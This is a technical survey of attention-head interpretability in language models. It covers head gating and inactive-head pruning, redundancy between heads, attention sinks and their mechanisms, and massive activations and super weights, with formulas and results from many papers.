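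$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}).$$

Here $y$ is the correct continuation of prompt $x$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the push stays small. The push opens gates when $\lambda>0$, giving $G^+$, and closes them when $\lambda<0$, giving $G^-$. A head that stays open in both fits helps with the task, and a head that stays closed in both interferes with it. A head that follows the push is irrelevant, and its irrelevance score is $G^+(1-G^-)$. For example, a head with $G^+=0.95$ and $G^-=0.05$ scores 0.90.

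With a cut-off of 0.5, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks, 64.6% to commonsense questions and 39.0% to mathematics. These shares were similar in all four models, but the irrelevant heads differed from run to run. Over ten runs with different random seeds, 84.0% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. For syntax, at most 1.5% of any model's heads helped in every run. Each run found a somewhat different set of heads that was enough for the task. The 63.0% therefore measures how many heads a model can do without at once, but does not show which heads are useless.

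The order in which heads are removed matters as well as the number. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in Qwen3-4B-Base fell faster when the heads its analysis had classed as combining information were removed first than when the same number of heads were removed at random. A general benchmark can also miss the loss of a head that a narrow skill depends on. In one experiment in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a single head cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.2%, while general accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

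### Heads that are inactive on one input

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many heads contribute little on a particular input, rather than looking for one set of heads to delete. It covers 14 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters: four from the Llama 3 family, four versions of OLMo 2 and six Qwen2.5 models. It starts with six scores, each based on a different definition of inactivity.

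| What the score measures | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low (attention falls on few tokens) |
| Norm of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average norm of all value vectors | Low |
| Norm of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average norm of the head's output | Low |

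They also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, for a total of 12 scores. This matters because typical sizes vary greatly with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of norm 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

The most successful score was the layer-normalised average output norm. Let $z_i^{(h)}=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{(h)}v_j^{(h)}$ be the output of head $h$ at token $i$, before the output projection. For a text of $N$ tokens and a layer of $H$ heads,

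$$s_h=\frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{m=1}^{H}n_m},\qquad n_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i^{(h)}\rVert_2 .$$

A head counts as inactive if $s_h$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, its average output must be less than a tenth of the layer's average.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the model on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, they computed the scores, zeroed every head on the inactive side of the threshold and recorded the model's answer. They repeated this with seven thresholds per score, chosen to select between 0 and 30% of heads, and zeroed random heads for comparison. They then measured what share of heads they could remove using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

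The share averaged 12.2% across the 14 models, against 4.6% when heads were selected by attention to the first token. The 12.2% is biased slightly upward because, for each model, it uses whichever of the other scores did best on the same questions used to measure the result. Results ranged from 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% in a version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned on human preferences. Layer-normalised output norm ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. On two easier tests with two answer choices per question, the average share was higher, at 21.4% on PIQA (physical commonsense) and 14.5% on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

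Attention weights alone miss many inactive heads because they are only half of the sum that makes up the output. Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over tokens whose value vectors all have norm 0.1. Its output cannot have a norm above 0.1, yet nothing about its attention map looks unusual. Another head may put 90% of its attention on a first token with a value vector near zero and the other 10% on a token with a value vector of norm 20. It looks like a textbook sink head, but its output has a norm of about 2. (Why so many heads attend to the first token in the first place is a separate question.)

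The sink is also not always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second, and OLMo 2 models use two sinks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the first-token threshold to 0.077 to select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, so a head could qualify with 92% of its attention on other tokens. On PIQA, the threshold for the same share was 0.265. First-token attention fails badly as a criterion in some models, but it allowed the most removals in three, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a signal for pruning.

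The thresholds for output norm varied less, from 0.435 to 0.473 across the three benchmarks. When 15% of heads count as inactive by this score, some of them still have outputs over 40% as large as their layer's average, so "inactive" here means only that a head's output is small relative to that average.

The size of the heads' outputs does not fully determine how many heads a model can lose. The share of heads that could be removed was 8.3% in the base version of OLMo 2 and 19.0% after supervised fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of scores. The later layers may have become more tolerant of missing inputs, or the measurement may be too noisy to be accurate to a tenth of a percent.

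The program chose a new set of heads to remove for every question, so the 12.2% is an average over thousands of different sets, not the share of heads that could be pruned permanently. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and could lose about 175 on a typical question, but not necessarily the same 175 each time. Permanent pruning could remove only heads that are inactive on nearly every input, and some heads are active only on certain kinds of text. The method also saves no computation, because the program must compute a head's output to measure its norm. The test used a single forward pass per question, so it doesn't cover longer generation, in which errors build up.

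Grouped-query attention also makes it harder to turn such counts into smaller models. A shared key/value head can be removed only when every query head in its group has been removed, and *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) builds this condition into its algorithm. If four query heads share each key/value head and 17% of query heads are inactive, independently of one another, the chance that all four in a group are inactive is $0.17^4$, or about one in 1,200.

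### Do heads duplicate one another?

Duplication would explain why different runs of head gating find different sets of sufficient heads. Most of the search for duplicates has concerned attention maps. In *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) measured the similarity of two maps $A$ and $A'$ over $n$ tokens as

$$S(A,A')=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left|A_{pj}-A'_{pj}\right|.$$

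The similarity of two attention maps is scored from 0, when they have no token in common, to 1, when they are identical. In a 24-layer BERT with 16 heads per layer, each head was matched with the most similar head in the layer before. The best match in a layer scored about 0.8, and 12 of the 16 heads scored around 0.6 or more.

Searching for the best match inflates such scores, but their experiment controlled for this. They trained one small BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data, then ran the same search on both. The model trained on random data had less similar maps, even when both models were given Wikipedia text. The similarity therefore comes from training on language, not from the architecture. Sink tokens can still exaggerate it. For example, the rows $(0.95, 0.05, 0)$ and $(0.95, 0, 0.05)$ score 0.95, even though they match only on the first token.

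Bhojanapalli and colleagues then trained models in which some heads copy the attention weights of an earlier layer instead of computing their own. These models matched or outperformed standard ones on several language and vision benchmarks. However, the copying heads kept their own value matrices, and the models were trained with the copying in place. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to work with fewer distinct attention maps, but it does not establish that heads in an already trained model are interchangeable.

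Later work reuses attention in trained models to process long texts faster. *Kascade* (2025) averages the attention of all heads in a layer and picks the tokens that receive the most. For most pairs of nearby layers, the tokens picked in one layer received more than 98% as much attention in the other layer as that layer's own top tokens did. The method therefore picks tokens in only a few "anchor" layers and reuses them in the layers that follow. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) has a related design, in which heads that use a list of tokens from another layer still compute attention over those tokens with their own keys and values.

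Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, applied the idea to heads within a layer. On an 8,000-token text, they took the 1,024 tokens to which one head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attended most and added up another head's attention to those tokens. Except in the first layer, the totals were very high. Some of this overlap comes from sinks, which every head's list is likely to include, but substantial overlap remained after the researchers removed the sink tokens and rescaled the remaining attention.

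Their method works in several steps:

1. It averages the queries and keys of all heads in a group to make one proxy head. The proxy is a blend of the group, not one of its members.
2. It computes the proxy's attention weights and uses the largest weight in each block of tokens to rank the blocks.
3. It estimates, for each real head, what share of blocks that head needs in order to cover a set fraction of its attention, such as 95%.
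4. Each real head takes that many blocks from the top of the shared ranking and computes ordinary attention within them.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one proxy could represent all 32 heads of a layer. With 69% of the attention computation skipped, the model averaged 90.2 on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, compared with 89.5 with full attention. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed about four proxies. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 64 heads per layer, a single proxy still worked but lowered the score from 65.0 to 62.2. Without the separate budgets in the third step, every head had to take the same number of blocks, and performance fell sooner as the method skipped more blocks.

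So the heads of a layer are largely redundant in which parts of a long text they attend to. Their outputs can still differ, because each head has its own OV matrix. If two heads both attend to "hot", one could write to the residual stream that the word is an adjective and the other that its opposite is "cold". None of these methods deletes a head's values or output, so their success is not evidence that either can be removed.

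### When removing a head helps

Some heads make a model worse at a particular task. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) zeroed single heads in four layers of four models and tested each altered model on 500 competition mathematics problems. Many removals raised accuracy in some category of problem. Removing one head of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%, the largest gain the paper highlights. Other heads were essential, and removing head 3 of the first layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in some of the models.

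The 16% gain should be adjusted downward, because the best heads were chosen on the same problems used to measure it. Each of the seven categories has about 70 problems. Suppose that removing a head changes the outcome on 7 of them, and that gains and losses are equally likely. The standard deviation of the change is then $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.6$ problems, or 3.8 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had 48 candidate heads, and the largest gain among them would be about 8 points by chance alone.

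The second experiment avoids this issue. It used separate training problems to learn which head to remove for each kind of question, then gave the model several attempts at each new problem, with a different head removed each time. The model was more likely to solve a problem at least once this way than with ordinary repeated sampling, or with the removed heads chosen at random from those whose removal had helped most on the training problems. Removing a head can therefore make a model solve some problems that it otherwise fails.

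Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, tested whether removing a fixed set of heads improves accuracy on new examples. They scored every head of a model on one set of examples, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing each of the 175 combinations of up to three of them. They then tested the best combination on new examples. Accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks. SmolLM3 improved most, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 68.0% to 74.3%. Most of the other gains were between one and three percentage points.

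It may seem odd that training would leave a harmful head in place. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter show how this can happen in a small attention model that learns two tasks in equal measure. Both tasks supply an input $U$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. In task A the correct answer doesn't depend on $U$, and in task B it includes the term $aU$. If the model gives $U$ the coefficient $t$, the average squared error due to $U$ is

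$$\tfrac12\left[t^2+(a-t)^2\right],$$

which is smallest at the compromise $t=a/2$. Each task then has an error of $a^2/4$. They prove that gradient descent from small starting weights gathers this compromise into particular heads. If one head holds all of it, deleting that head reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to $a^2$. The average error doubles, from $a^2/4$ to $a^2/2$, so the head was worth having for the two tasks together. If the heads removed from SmolLM3 were compromises of this kind, the model should have become worse at something other than arithmetic.

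## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

In most trained language models, many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink, and a head that puts most of its attention there a sink head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces descriptions of the pattern back to 2019, under names such as "null attention". The current name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). The first token is often a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) marker that the tokenizer puts before every text, but ordinary words in that position can become sinks too.

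### Measuring sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the weight that head $h$ puts on the first token over all $T$ tokens of a text, and count the heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_1^{(h)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i1}^{(h)},\qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon}=\frac{\text{number of heads with }\alpha_1^{(h)}>\epsilon}{\text{number of heads}}.$$

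With $\epsilon=0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens, 99.0% of the heads in Llama-3-8B qualified, as did 92.5% in Llama-2-7B and 77.0% in GPT-2-XL. On random tokens the shares were 91.2%, 90.1% and 70.3%, so the effect depends little on the meaning of the text. Sinks appeared even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

The measure depends on the length of the text. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. This averages 0.07 over 64 tokens but 0.34 over 8 tokens, so every such head would count as a sink head on the shorter text. The threshold also matters, because a head that passes at 0.3 may still send most of its attention to other tokens. With $\epsilon=0.8$ and a different set of prompts, Barbero and colleagues counted only 46.0% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B as sink heads.

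### A way to output nothing

The simplest account starts with the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. For example, suppose a head reads from five tokens whose values, simplified to single numbers, are 0.05 for the first token and 2, −1, 3 and 2 for the four words after it.

| Scores of the five tokens | Weight on the first token | Head's output |
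|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.200 | 1.21 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.974 | 0.09 |
| 5, 0, 0, 9, 0 | 0.018 | 2.95 |

In the first row no word matches the query, but the head still adds the average of all five values to the residual stream. In the second row the first token has a high score and a value near zero, so the head adds almost nothing. The head attends mostly to this sink unless a word matches strongly, as in the third row, where the matching word's score exceeds the sink's and the head copies that word's value.

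Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head that does nothing by this route must have a sink value close to zero. Suppose a token $s$ receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output has a norm of at most $\delta$. The other tokens contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's own contribution cannot exceed $\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}$, and

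$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

In the second row of the table, this bound is 0.17, and the sink's actual value is 0.05. Fesser and colleagues describe another signature, a single dominant singular value in the head's QK matrix, which can set when the head switches off. Neither signature is proof on its own. A sink can also have a value of ordinary size, and the head then adds nearly the same vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast, and they found both kinds of sink in pretrained image models.

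Small value vectors at the first token are well documented in language models. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B they are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value norm and BOS the smallest. Whether a head acts as a sink can also depend on the type of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in Llama-2-7B that is a sink head on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code.

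The strongest argument for this account is a proof that some tasks cannot be done without a sink. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considers a single attention layer that must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. As the layer's worst-case error shrinks, the weight on BOS at every non-trigger position must approach one. If some weight stayed on ordinary tokens, the output could be zero only if the value matrix mapped those tokens to nearly zero, but then the layer could not output their average at the trigger. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task without a sink by replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to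 sum to one. The theorem applies to real heads only to the extent that their task resembles this one, though the apostrophe head's behaviour is close to it.

Gu and colleagues tested this account by training a small Llama-style model in which every head had an extra learnable key with its value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2% to zero, 73.3% of heads used the extra key as a sink instead, and the loss barely changed. When they fixed the extra value at a norm of 20 instead, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.9% used the first token. Heads evidently used whichever key let them add the least to the residual stream.

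A substitute doesn't always replace the first token so completely. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learnable sink added to the model absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

### Protection against over-mixing

The no-op account explains what a sink does within one head, but not why so many heads in a model would do nothing. Barbero and colleagues argue that this inactivity helps limit over-mixing. Each attention layer adds averages of other tokens' vectors to a token's own. Over many layers and long texts, this averaging can make the vectors so similar that the model loses the differences between tokens.

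They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$'s initial vector alters token $j$'s vector $L$ layers later, and derive an upper bound:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}\bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

The sum runs over all routes by which information can pass from $i$ to $j$. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection, and $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. The derivation ignores how the change affects the attention weights. Suppose a head gives each of ten tokens a weight of 0.1. A route with two such steps contributes $0.1^2=0.01$. If 90% of the attention moves to a sink, the weights fall to about 0.01 and the route contributes 0.0001.

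A test of this in Gemma 7B changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and compared the model's internal vectors before and after. The change spread much further through the other tokens without BOS. This agrees with the account, but the comparison is confounded because a model always trained with BOS may behave abnormally in other ways without it.

The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of sink heads at $\epsilon=0.8$ rose from 46.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73.5% at 70 billion and 78.3% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained 120-million-parameter models on the same total number of tokens but with different sequence lengths. Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on 128-token sequences and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

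### A bias toward nearby tokens

Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help a model predict from recent words. They observed that sink heads attend mostly to tokens near the query, apart from the sink itself. On their account, a head that can attend to the whole text uses the first token to reduce the influence of distant tokens when those tokens don't help the prediction.

The sink can shift the balance toward heads that attend to nearby tokens by reducing the output of other heads more. It doesn't change the relative weights of near and distant tokens within a head, because the softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, so a sink shrinks the weights on all other tokens by the same factor.

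Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the baseline, the loss covered positions 1 to 4,096, and the sink ratio, based on Gu and colleagues' measure, was 46.0%. When they excluded the first 1,023 positions from the loss, so that the model was never trained to predict from a short context, the ratio fell to 13.0% with no change in perplexity. In three further runs without short contexts, the ratio was between 1.2% and 8.0%.

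### Where the accounts disagree

The over-mixing and short-range accounts predict opposite results for these runs. Under the over-mixing account, a model trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context should have more sinks, because it faces the most mixing. Sun and colleagues also varied the maximum length while keeping short contexts in the loss, and the ratio was 42.1% at 256 tokens, 46.3% at 1,024 and 46.0% at 4,096. So the steep rise that Barbero and colleagues saw in small models does not continue over this range in a larger one.

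The drop to 13.0% could also mean that sinks moved to other tokens, if the sink ratio counts only the first. When Gu and colleagues trained a model with the first five tokens left out of the loss, sinks appeared among all five instead of only on the first. With 1,023 tokens left out, sinks could have moved to any of them. The largest activations in this model rose from 3,818 to 38,470, so at least some tokens still carried massive activations, which usually accompany sinks in standard models. Counting sinks at every position would show whether they moved.

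The growth of sinks with model size in the Llama 3.1 family also does little to distinguish between the explanations. Larger models have more layers to mix tokens, but they also have more heads. If these heads are more specialised, each would be idle on a larger share of inputs, which would produce more sinks on the no-op account alone.

If the no-op account is right, heads that can shut themselves off in another way should need fewer sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites a case in which a learned gate on each head's output cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Together with the zero-value key, this makes the no-op account the best supported of the three as a description of what a sink does in a head. It is compatible with the other two, which offer reasons for a head to be quiet, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much each reason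 contributes.

### Why the first position?

Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so every head passes on its value vector unmixed, whereas later tokens receive averages of several value vectors. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to create a sink. In texts without BOS, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer.

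| Model | Heads with a sink on token 16, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

By contrast, giving the first token's key the rotary position of a randomly chosen later token made little difference in four of the models and increased the share in Mistral-7B. The test changed only the key, so it does not rule out every effect of rotary position encoding.

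Texts that repeat a single token provide a further check. Every token in them receives an average of identical value vectors, which is the same as receiving no mixture. Kiya and colleagues found massive activations at every position of such texts in Llama-3.2-3B. Attention therefore had no single token to concentrate on, which explains why Gu and colleagues' measure drops to exactly zero on repeated tokens in the Llama models.

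Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created a sink at the tenth token after the first by similar masking in Llama-2-7B. They also created one without changing the mask, by scaling up the difference between that token's mixed value vector and the average one. Multiplying the whole vector by the same factor did not produce a sink, so the difference from the average matters, not the vector's length. In models of this type, an early feed-forward block produces massive activations in response to the unmixed vector.

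The token's identity matters more in some models than in others. When Kiya and colleagues exchanged BOS with the 16th token, 91.8% of the heads in Llama-2-7B still had a sink on the first position, and 76.0% had one on the relocated BOS. In Mistral-7B the shares were 16.8% and 63.8%, so its sinks mostly moved with BOS. Training data can also change where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues always put the same token in the second or third position during training, the sink formed there instead of on the first token. The mask makes the first token easy to identify, but a model can learn to use another token that is just as predictable.

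### How a head singles out the sink

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than average. The token still gets high attention scores, which are dot products of queries and keys, because its keys point in nearly the same direction as typical queries.

For example, suppose $d_{\text{head}}$ is 128 and a query has length 20. A sink key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.8 to the query scores $20\times5\times0.8/\sqrt{128}\approx7.1$. A key three times as long with a cosine of 0.05 scores only 1.3. If the text has one sink and 63 tokens with keys like this, the sink receives 83% of the attention.

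For this to work on every text, the sink's key has to stay nearly the same while the words change. Sun and colleagues explain how it does. In a sink token with massive activations, a few channels are so large that RMSNorm shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The large channels also keep nearly fixed ratios to each other, so the normalised vector is almost the same for every such token. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of these channels, the key is approximately

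$$k_s\approx\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\tilde h_{s,c}\,W_K[c,:],$$

where $W_K[c,:]$ is row $c$ of the key matrix. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually lie along only one or two directions. In sink heads, typical queries lie closer to those directions than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries are about equally far from both. The same algebra applies to the value vector, so a head can silence its sinks on all texts if its value matrix maps this one near-constant vector to something close to zero.

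If sinks depend on keeping the sink's key apart from all other keys, they should be harder to form in heads with few dimensions. Sun and colleagues varied the head dimension while keeping its product with the number of heads constant. The sink ratio rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 46.0% with 32 heads of dimension 128. Other models that Sun and colleagues trained had sinks with much smaller activations, so massive activations are not the only way to obtain a stable key.

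### The circuit in GPT-2, and why it is not universal

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular parameters in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query, and a learned position vector $p_i$ to the embedding at position $i$. Apart from terms that are the same for every key and so cancel in the softmax, the score before scaling is

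$$\tilde h_iW_Q\cdot\tilde h_jW_K\;+\;b_Q\cdot\tilde h_jW_K .$$

The second term does not depend on the query token $i$. If it is large for $j=1$, every token in the text tends to attend to the first.

Many heads attend to the first token because its key points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, while the keys for all later positions point away from it. The first layer's feed-forward block gives the first position vector extreme values in three of the 768 channels, and the key matrix carries those channels into each head's key, producing this alignment.

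To check that these parts cause the sink, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered them one at a time. They measured the average attention that tokens 21 to 40 gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11, across 300 short texts. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
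| Give token 1 the position vector of token 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

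The controls make this result convincing. Erasing the first word has no effect, and neither does swapping the raw position vectors after the feed-forward block has transformed them. Swapping the transformed signals reduces the first token's attention to an even share. The query bias explains only part of the sink, however, since the first token still receives seven times its even share without it. Skipping every feed-forward block or removing every position vector damages the whole model, so those two rows are weaker evidence about the circuit.

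Other models have sinks without these parts. Llama has no query bias. Sun and colleagues trained a model with attention blocks in place of all its feed-forward blocks, and its sink ratio was 73.9%. Gu and colleagues trained one with no position encoding, and 20.4% of its heads had a sink on the first token, compared with 18.2% in a model with rotary encoding. So no single circuit can account for all sinks, though different circuits may do the same job. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that if a model's normalised vectors all share a constant component, the query matrix can turn it into a substitute for the missing bias.

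### Why the first token can matter more than the heads that attend to it

Programs that generate long texts can save memory by discarding the oldest keys and values from the cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity then jumps by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens leave the cache, and that keeping four of them restores it. Yet researchers can zero out many of the heads that attend to the first token with little effect.

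The softmax example explains the difference. In its second row, the head puts 97.4% of its attention on the sink and outputs 0.09. Zeroing the head changes that output only slightly, to 0. But deleting the first token makes the head divide all its attention among the four words, which multiplies each word's weight by 38 and raises the output to 1.5. Hundreds of otherwise idle heads can share one sink, so deleting that token makes each of them add an unwanted mixture of values to the stream.

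Fesser and colleagues observed the same asymmetry in image models. Setting the value of a no-op sink to zero had little effect on the model's final representations, but preventing other tokens from attending to the sink had a much larger effect.

The model needs a sink, but it does not have to be a particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with BOS always in first place, then removed BOS at test time. The share of sink heads fell from 90.8% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to 1,900). Some of that damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of sinks. In a model trained without a fixed BOS, removing BOS raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70, because the first word of the text became the sink.

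When a program discards the oldest tokens from the cache, the oldest remaining token cannot take over as the sink in the same way. The model computed its key and value when other tokens still preceded it, so its value contains information from those tokens and its key is an ordinary one. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that in models with sliding-window attention, the first token of the whole text became a sink, but the first visible token of a later window typically did not.

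Attention to the first token is often a poor guide to which heads to delete, as tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed. The Llama-2-7B head that is idle on Wikipedia articles is active on code, so deleting it because of its behaviour on prose could harm the model's performance on code. If a sink's value is not close to zero, the head also adds a nearly constant vector that later layers may rely on.

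## How can a few weights produce enormous activations?

The near-constant keys behind many attention sinks come from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed channels of a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest can exceed 2,600 in a layer where the median value is 0.2. An early feed-forward block produces these values in a single step, and in some models one weight accounts for much of the effect.

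### Outlier channels, massive activations and super weights

BERT provided an early sign that transformers depend on a few extreme values. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies every channel by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that channels 308 and 381 of BERT-base had scaling factors and biases far from the average in at least half of the layers. Setting these parameters to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 values but raised the loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random channels raised it only to 2.31. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are, zeroing the two unusual channels lowered the score by 44.1 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the channels before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so fine-tuning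 can evidently compensate for their absence on these tasks.

In BERT, up to 95% of tokens had unusually large values in the outlier channels. Massive activations are much rarer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. LLaMA2-7B has at most four in a text, in channels 1415 and 2533 of the first token and the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

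Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four enormous activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the four to their average values over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these activations as constants, and their exact values give it almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$.

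Not every model depends on its massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, this time with a BOS token at the start of each text:

| Model | WikiText perplexity, intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | $2.76\times10^{24}$ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | $2.62\times10^{7}$ |
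| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their means changed WikiText perplexity by at most 0.02 in any model. Owen and colleagues found no property that reliably separates the models that collapse from those that don't. OLMo 2 7B, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, had no massive activations.

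In 2024, Yu and colleagues traced massive activations back to individual weights. Zeroing one weight in Llama-7B, which they called a super weight, raised perplexity to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. All the super weights were in the down-projection of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer. In two models, they stayed at the same coordinates after instruction tuning.

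### The life cycle of a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each block adds to the residual stream. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and feed-forward. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds extreme values to certain channels of the spike tokens (the tokens that carry massive activations). The middle blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same channels, so the activations there stay almost constant for most of the network. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as block 4's but with the opposite sign, which returns the activations to an ordinary range.

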